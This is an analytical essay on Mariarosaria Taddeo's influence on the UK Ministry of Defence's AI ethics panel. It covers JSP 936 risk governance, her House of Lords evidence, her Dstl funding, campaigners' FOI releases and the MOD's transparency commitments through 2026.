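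Under JSP 936, teams must assess ethical risk at the start of a project and again if it changes materially. They rate the likelihood and impact of any risk that remains after mitigation. Minor and moderate risks stay within the organisation concerned, such as the Army or the Royal Navy. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, for example the committee that approves investments. Severe and critical risks go to the second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. The Ministry of Defence also gives special attention to AI used for kinetic effects and to novel or contentious uses.

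This resembles the tolerance thresholds, because in both schemes scrutiny increases with a risk's likelihood and impact. But rating risks like this is ordinary practice, and the MOD already had a separate rulebook on risk management. The MOD's scheme lacks the feature specific to Taddeo's proposal, an outside body that varies how strictly a requirement applies. The nearest equivalent is a provision for "tailoring", which lets projects depart from requirements they cannot meet if they assess and manage the added risk. The MOD's own people decide whether that is acceptable.

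Parts of her human-centricity example do reappear in JSP 936. Teams must identify everyone a system could affect, assess the effects on them, and show that the benefits outweigh any harm. JSP 936 also recommends, but does not require, that they consider the environment. All of this follows so directly from the wording of the 2022 principle that officials could easily have arrived at it without her. JSP 936's rule that teams must halt a system that poses unacceptable ethical risks is close to the "overridable uses" of the 2021 paper, though safety regulators impose similar rules on other equipment.

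The Ministry of Defence went against her research on two matters. It accepts that it may be impossible to explain an individual decision by an AI system, and relies on testing to judge the overall risk, whereas Taddeo and her co-authors had argued in 2021 for systems designed to be explainable. It also expects that teams will "almost always" have to balance the principles against one another themselves, which is the ethics devolution her board was meant to prevent.

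Each major defence organisation must have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that suitable checks are in place. Its executive board must send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. For large or ethically risky projects, JSP 936 recommends but does not require an ethics manager and an "Independent Ethics Assurance mechanism". This is the closest it comes to an independent board, though the ethics manager can be someone who already manages safety or quality in the same organisation.

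Other people developed the practical tools. David Whetham's team produced the training tool, and a Dstl specialist in human factors presented an ethics risk toolkit to the panel in September 2024. The toolkit begins with a short assessment, and teams whose projects score medium or higher then consult experts. In its minutes, the Ministry of Defence credits the toolkit to Dstl and does not mention Taddeo's method. Some of her ideas may still have reached the toolkit informally, since McNeish, her Dstl co-author from 2021, had commented on a draft of the 2024 paper.

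### The first year and the policy refresh

A year later, the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarised the senior officers' first statements. The officers do not test or certify AI systems, and staff manage risks "at the lowest appropriate level". In every statement, officers raised the need for more suitably qualified people, which the ministry called the most significant challenge. This gives some support to the warning about ethics devolution, since JSP 936 depends on local staff making difficult judgements. But the shortage is of AI expertise in general, so a central board would draw on the same small pool.

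The summary also contains the case against her proposal. The Army wanted governance that was not "overly bureaucratic", and the Ministry of Defence reported that clear rules had given teams the confidence to move faster. Most organisations had sought outside challenge while developing AI, so there was some external scrutiny without a board. These are the organisations' accounts of themselves, summarised by the ministry they belong to. In the same document, the ministry calls the panel "instrumental" in developing the principles and credits it with advising on the Defence AI Strategy, although the published minutes record little advice on the strategy beyond the principles.

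By December 2025 officials wanted to refresh the 2022 policy, citing rapid technical change since the launch of ChatGPT and a new Strategic Defence Review. The Ministry of Defence's minutes record the panel's suggestions without names. Members wanted more attention to agentic AI, cyber security and the ethical risks of not using AI. They also wanted people to have established ways of disagreeing with a machine. The last two ideas are both in the 2021 paper, which warns against underusing AI and calls for protecting people's ability to contest its decisions. Taddeo was present and may have raised them, but other members could have done so. Blanchard, by then at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argued as a guest speaker that the safety of AI decision aids depends on whether users can challenge their output. The minutes contain no discussion of an ethics board with decision-making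 powers.

Dstl was meanwhile funding Taddeo's later project at Oxford. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, the first phase studied external obstacles to ethical governance, including geopolitical rivalry and public narratives that put military superiority first. The second examined organisations from within and produced policy proposals and a framework for handling tensions between defence necessity and ethical principles. The timing would have allowed the work to inform the refresh. The project's funding notice includes the ministry's standard contract wording, "supplied in confidence to the Authority", so some of her latest advice may never become public.

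## Her public account and the response to it

Taddeo spoke publicly about the panel on 27 April 2023, when she gave evidence to the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems. Eight days earlier, she had presented to the panel her method for applying the principles. She gave evidence alongside Alexander Blanchard, her co-author, and Verity Coyle of Amnesty International. The hearing lasted about an hour and a half and was mostly about autonomous weapons. The panel came up only towards the end, when Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, and the Bishop of Coventry asked how it worked.

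The MOD's confidentiality rule limited what Taddeo could tell the committee. Before she answered, the chair, Lord Lisvane, pointed out that parliamentary privilege protected all witnesses from legal action over their evidence. Taddeo said she hoped not to use it. She then described the panel's work in general terms and did not identify any change she had asked for.

### Drafts, feedback and a "stick"

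The bishop asked what power members had and how seriously officials took them. Taddeo replied that members had so far received drafts and commented on them (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). She described her own feedback as "very specific", for example about using some words rather than others, and said officials had taken the feedback "very seriously".

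The minutes support the first part of her account. Her recorded comments of March 2021 are mostly about words, such as "humanity" and "accountability". Saying that advice was taken seriously is a weaker claim than saying it was adopted, and it is consistent with the officials' report that members' written comments had led to minor changes. Her account left out her research presentation, which the panel had heard by then. She may have omitted it because of the confidentiality rule, or because the bishop had asked about the ministry's texts.

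She also told the committee that the panel had not discussed autonomous weapons, though the subject might come to it in future. The panel's task did not include these weapons, but members did comment on the published weapons policy in July 2022.

The bishop had also asked whether the panel was influencing practice. Taddeo saw "concrete interest and effort" in applying the principles, but she did not credit the panel with it. She said that an advisory panel was not responsible for applying the principles and should not be. She compared the principles to those in a constitution, which are general and written in plain language. She thought practitioners working alone might turn them into simple operational measures and overlook cases in which one principle has to give way to another. She also thought that a defence ministry would not necessarily have the expertise needed.

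She therefore wanted one body to guide how the principles were put into practice, and another with "a stick", able to review or veto what the MOD did. In her research for Dstl, however, a single board would interpret the principles and might also rule on projects. She was less definite about what should happen to the existing panel. She told Browne that the stronger powers belonged with other bodies, but a few minutes later told the bishop that the new board could be "the ethics advisory panel or another panel", provided it had a different remit.

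### Lord Browne's questions

Browne thought that *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* contradicted itself. The MOD described the panel in one passage as advising on policy for the safe and responsible use of AI, but stated in another that the panel had played no part in policy on lethal autonomous weapons or AI safety. Browne argued that people who advise the responsible official must have some effect on the policy.

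Taddeo saw no contradiction, because the MOD had convened the panel to advise on drafting the principles. In her view, leaving weapons out had created a "safe space" for other, equally severe ethical problems that the argument over weapons would otherwise have crowded out. This is a fair answer on weapons, and that morning's hearing somewhat supported it. But it doesn't explain why a panel on "safe and responsible" AI had no role in safety policy, and neither of them returned to that point.

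Browne also asked what qualified someone for membership, what process Taddeo had gone through, and whether anyone had asked about her interests. He said some members' interests were obvious but the academics' were much less so, and asked whether the government funded any of their research. Taddeo replied that she had not been involved in choosing members and that these were very good questions for the MOD. She did not describe her own appointment or say whether officials had asked her to declare her interests.

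The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Expert Advisory Panel TORs* (2020) already required members to disclose conflicts of interest before taking part in any panel business, and the permanent secretary would decide whether a conflict ruled someone out. But the ministry had not published these terms, so Browne could not have known of the rule or checked whether officials followed it.

Taddeo said she had "a clear, but not secret, conflict of interest" because Dstl funded part of her research. She had also given her title as Dstl ethics fellow when she introduced herself. Blanchard held a Dstl fellowship too, so the MOD's research arm supported the posts of two of the three witnesses that morning.

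Taddeo defended the panel's mixed membership, arguing that a body that discusses legitimate but conflicting interests should represent all of them, as long as there is a balance and the discussion is free. She said the panel met both conditions, but nobody outside it could check this at the time. When asked for her view, Coyle said she had no information about what the panel had been discussing.

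### What the Dstl funding means for her evidence

An academic who depends on a ministry for research money may avoid offending it. Dstl supported Taddeo's work for most of the panel's existence, and she could reasonably have hoped for more support. There may also be a selection effect, since scholars who think armed forces should not use AI at all are unlikely to seek a Dstl fellowship. Taddeo told the Lords that she was "not dogmatically against" autonomous weapons and was open to compromise. An adviser with that outlook is easier for the MOD to work with than an outright opponent, whoever pays for the research.

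The connection probably also helped her as an adviser, since it gave her Dstl co-authors and some knowledge of how defence projects run, which an outsider would have struggled to acquire. There is little sign in the record that it kept her quiet. Her main proposal would have taken decisions away from the ministry that funded her. At the same hearing she complained that states had defined autonomous weapons "cynically", setting thresholds so high that they could keep developing such weapons under another name.

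She also criticised the government's civilian policy. Lord Sarfraz asked whether the recent White Paper on AI regulation, which left each regulator to apply five general principles in its own field, was consistent with the MOD's policy. Taddeo liked the attention to different fields but rejected what she took to be the paper's premise, that regulation hinders innovation. She also thought it unwise to rely on non-statutory measures for weapons, where the law was unsettled. Two years later Dstl funded another of her projects, so her criticism does not seem to have lost her its support.

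The funding created a different problem for her as a witness. She was recommending a board to interpret the principles while Dstl was paying her to work out how such a board should reason. If the MOD had accepted the idea, it would have needed more of her kind of expertise. She disclosed the funding, but did not connect it to this proposal in her answers about the panel. This is no reason to dismiss the proposal, because anyone can assess the arguments for it. The funding makes her criticisms of the MOD somewhat more credible, since she had something to lose by making them, but it calls for more caution about her assurances that officials listened and that discussion was free.

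### Drone Wars UK and the released papers

Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against the development of autonomous weapons, also stressed in its report on the hearing that her criticisms came from someone close to the ministry, who sat on its panel and received money from its laboratory. It urged the Lords committee to speak out.

The group misread Taddeo's remark that an hour and a half, with many well-prepared experts in the room, had not been enough to "scratch the surface" of the issues. It took this as a doubt about the panel's effectiveness. She was almost certainly talking about the Lords hearing, which began at ten and was due to finish at about half past eleven, and she was using it to argue that defence organisations need such panels.

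In August 2023 Drone Wars UK published six documents that the MOD had released under the Freedom of Information Act: the panel's terms of reference and the records of its first five meetings. Under the terms, the panel was to advise on the principles, a framework for implementing them, and governance to ensure ethical outcomes. Drone Wars UK pointed out that after more than two years only the principles were finished, while AI systems were still being developed. It blamed the delay on officials rather than the panel's members, who seemed to have a "keen appetite" for the work. It also complained that final decisions on ethics remained with the people responsible for winning battles.

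The complaint about pace was justified, since the MOD did not publish JSP 936 until November 2024, three years and eight months after the panel's first meeting. The MOD had redacted the details of the draft that officials showed the panel in April 2023, so the group could not judge how far the work had got. The group's claim that senior officials were losing interest was less well supported. It had noticed that a director general, rather than a permanent secretary, chaired the April 2023 meeting, but the second permanent secretary chaired the next five meetings.

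Drone Wars UK and Taddeo agreed about secrecy and the panel's lack of power, but Taddeo wants institutions that would let the armed forces use AI within ethical limits. In its 2026 article on the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, Drone Wars UK was sceptical that anyone can make military AI ethical and called for resistance to the rush to deploy it. A board with a veto might therefore satisfy Taddeo but not the campaigners.

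### Opening the records

The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021) show that panel members pressed for openness in October of that year, well before the hearing. Taddeo told the Lords that members raised the openness of "processes, notes and records" whenever they met. Her evidence was useful because it made public a complaint that other members shared.

The MOD gave way on transparency in stages. On 15 September 2023, shortly after Drone Wars UK had put the early minutes online, officials agreed to publish the minutes of future meetings and to work towards a transparency report. The chair said that interest in the panel was growing and mentioned the Lords inquiry. The Lords committee had recommended more transparency about the panel's advice. According to the minutes of January 2024, the MOD replied in a letter published in November 2023 that transparency and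 challenge were central to its approach. It was exploring whether to publish the panel's terms of reference, membership and minutes and, potentially, an annual transparency report.

The committee published its final report in December 2023. When the panel met in January, members welcomed the report's attention to the panel's transparency and urged the MOD to publish as much detail as it could. The ministry had already agreed to publish minutes, so the final report cannot have caused that decision, although the committee's inquiry probably helped. The hearing, the members' complaints and the freedom-of-information request all came within a few months of one another, and no published document shows which influenced the decision most.

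| Material | Commitment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Members' names | Promised in the terms of reference, April 2020 | Published with the policy in June 2022 |
| Members' conflicts of interest | Promised in the terms of reference, April 2020 | Officials undertook in May 2024 to collect them; no published register has come to light |
| Terms of reference | Offered as an option in the letter of November 2023 | Already online through Drone Wars UK; later published by the MOD |
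| Minutes | Agreed in September 2023 for future meetings | Earlier sets published by May 2024, later ones as a matter of routine |
| Transparency report | "Work towards" one, September 2023; an option in January 2024 | No report on the panel's discussions has come to light |

The closest thing to a transparency report is *Laying the Groundwork*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in October 2025 as part of its "transparency commitment", but only one short paragraph of it is about the panel. In 2023, officials had agreed to work towards a report on the breadth of the panel's discussions. On its web page about the panel, the ministry mentions terms of reference, membership and minutes, but neither a register of interests nor a transparency report.

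A register would reveal little new about Taddeo, because the minutes usually list her Dstl post beside her name. It would matter more for her colleagues. The attendance lists show that Nick Colosimo works for BAE Systems, but they do not mention the Dstl contract held by David Whetham's team. Browne had asked specifically about government-funded academic research like this.

The published minutes also address only part of his complaint. He wanted to know what the advice was and what effect it had, and said he cared less about who gave it. The minutes outline the advice but rarely record what officials did with a particular suggestion. Those of March 2021, July 2022 and April 2023 link at least some comments to named members. In those of September 2023, January 2024, May 2024 and December 2025, comments made in discussion are not attributed. Anonymity may help members speak freely, but it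 makes Taddeo's influence harder to trace in the later period, when the MOD was writing JSP 936.

### The book and the 2025 podcast

Taddeo's 2024 book brought together about 16 years of work on the subject. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 19 February 2025* (2025) record that the chair congratulated her on the book and on a launch at the Italian Embassy that some members had attended, which suggests that her public criticism had not damaged her relations with the panel.

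The following month she discussed the book with Sir Chris Deverell, a retired general, on the Oxford Internet Institute podcast *How Can AI Be Deployed Ethically in the Defence Sector?* She said she had written it partly because of what she had heard from people at the MOD, Dstl and NATO. They had shown a genuine interest in ethical questions but worried that separate teams, such as cyber and procurement, would each deal with ethics in their own way. She wanted to offer them a single approach.

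She was more critical of the principles than she had been before the Lords. She said the British, US and NATO principles could apply equally to a bank, a hospital or a school, and so "miss the point about the application of force". When Deverell defended the British principles as sound, she agreed, but called them insufficient because they could have dealt more openly with justice in war. She welcomed the MOD's current work on applying the principles and balancing them against military necessity.

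Her criticism is slightly too broad when applied to the British text, which mentions military necessity under human-centricity. It is also in some tension with her advice in March 2021, when she warned the panel that the draft principle of Humanity could distract from the wide range of uses of AI. The MOD's final principles cover that range, which is partly why they would suit a bank. The two positions are compatible if general principles are supplemented by further ones for the use of force, and her 2021 paper suggested this approach by treating combat separately. It is not on record whether she proposed this to the panel before the MOD published its policy.

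Taddeo argued that a policy has less legitimacy than a law and that some questions about autonomous weapons "require proper laws", backed by public debate. Deverell replied that the government would point to international humanitarian law, which already binds it. Taddeo then qualified her position, saying that new law might not be necessary but that states still had to work out how to apply the existing rules when AI is involved, above all how to hold individuals responsible. Deverell also warned that if the debate took decades, Britain would leave itself vulnerable to adversaries who had not waited.

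The presenter introduced Taddeo as a member of the MOD's panel, but nobody asked her to assess it and she did not volunteer an opinion. The podcast is therefore no evidence that she had changed her 2023 judgement that the panel was a good first step but not enough. Her criticism of the principles, however, had sharpened. In 2023 she was mainly concerned with who would interpret them, and by 2025 she was also publicly criticising what they left out.

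### Too few meetings, then a new group

The panel did not meet again until 3 December 2025, nine and a half months after its February session. In that time the government published its Strategic Defence Review and reorganised the Ministry of Defence (MOD). In December, members told officials that the review had been a "missed opportunity" because it did not sufficiently recognise the MOD's responsibility for shaping the rules and norms on military AI. They also asked for more frequent meetings. Taddeo attended, but the MOD does not name the members who made either point, so neither can be attributed to her.

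The agenda shows why they wanted more time. The meeting was scheduled for ninety minutes, the same length as the Lords hearing that she thought had barely begun to cover the subject. In that time members heard about the reorganisation, discussed how to update the 2022 policy, and debated a presentation by Blanchard on AI that supports targeting decisions. Officials invited them to send further thoughts on the policy afterwards, so part of the advice was again left to correspondence that outsiders can't see.

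In June 2026 the government announced a taskforce to get AI to the armed forces faster, with "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". According to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, the MOD would also set up an AI Expert Advisory Group, "building on the foundations" of the ethics panel. Drone Wars UK reported that the group had replaced the panel and commented that the ministry apparently preferred experts to ethics. This criticism is somewhat unfair, since the announcement lists ethical experts among the intended members. But the group will also include specialists in technology and operational delivery, and the government did not mention any power to review or veto projects. It also did not name the members, so it is unclear whether Taddeo is one of them.
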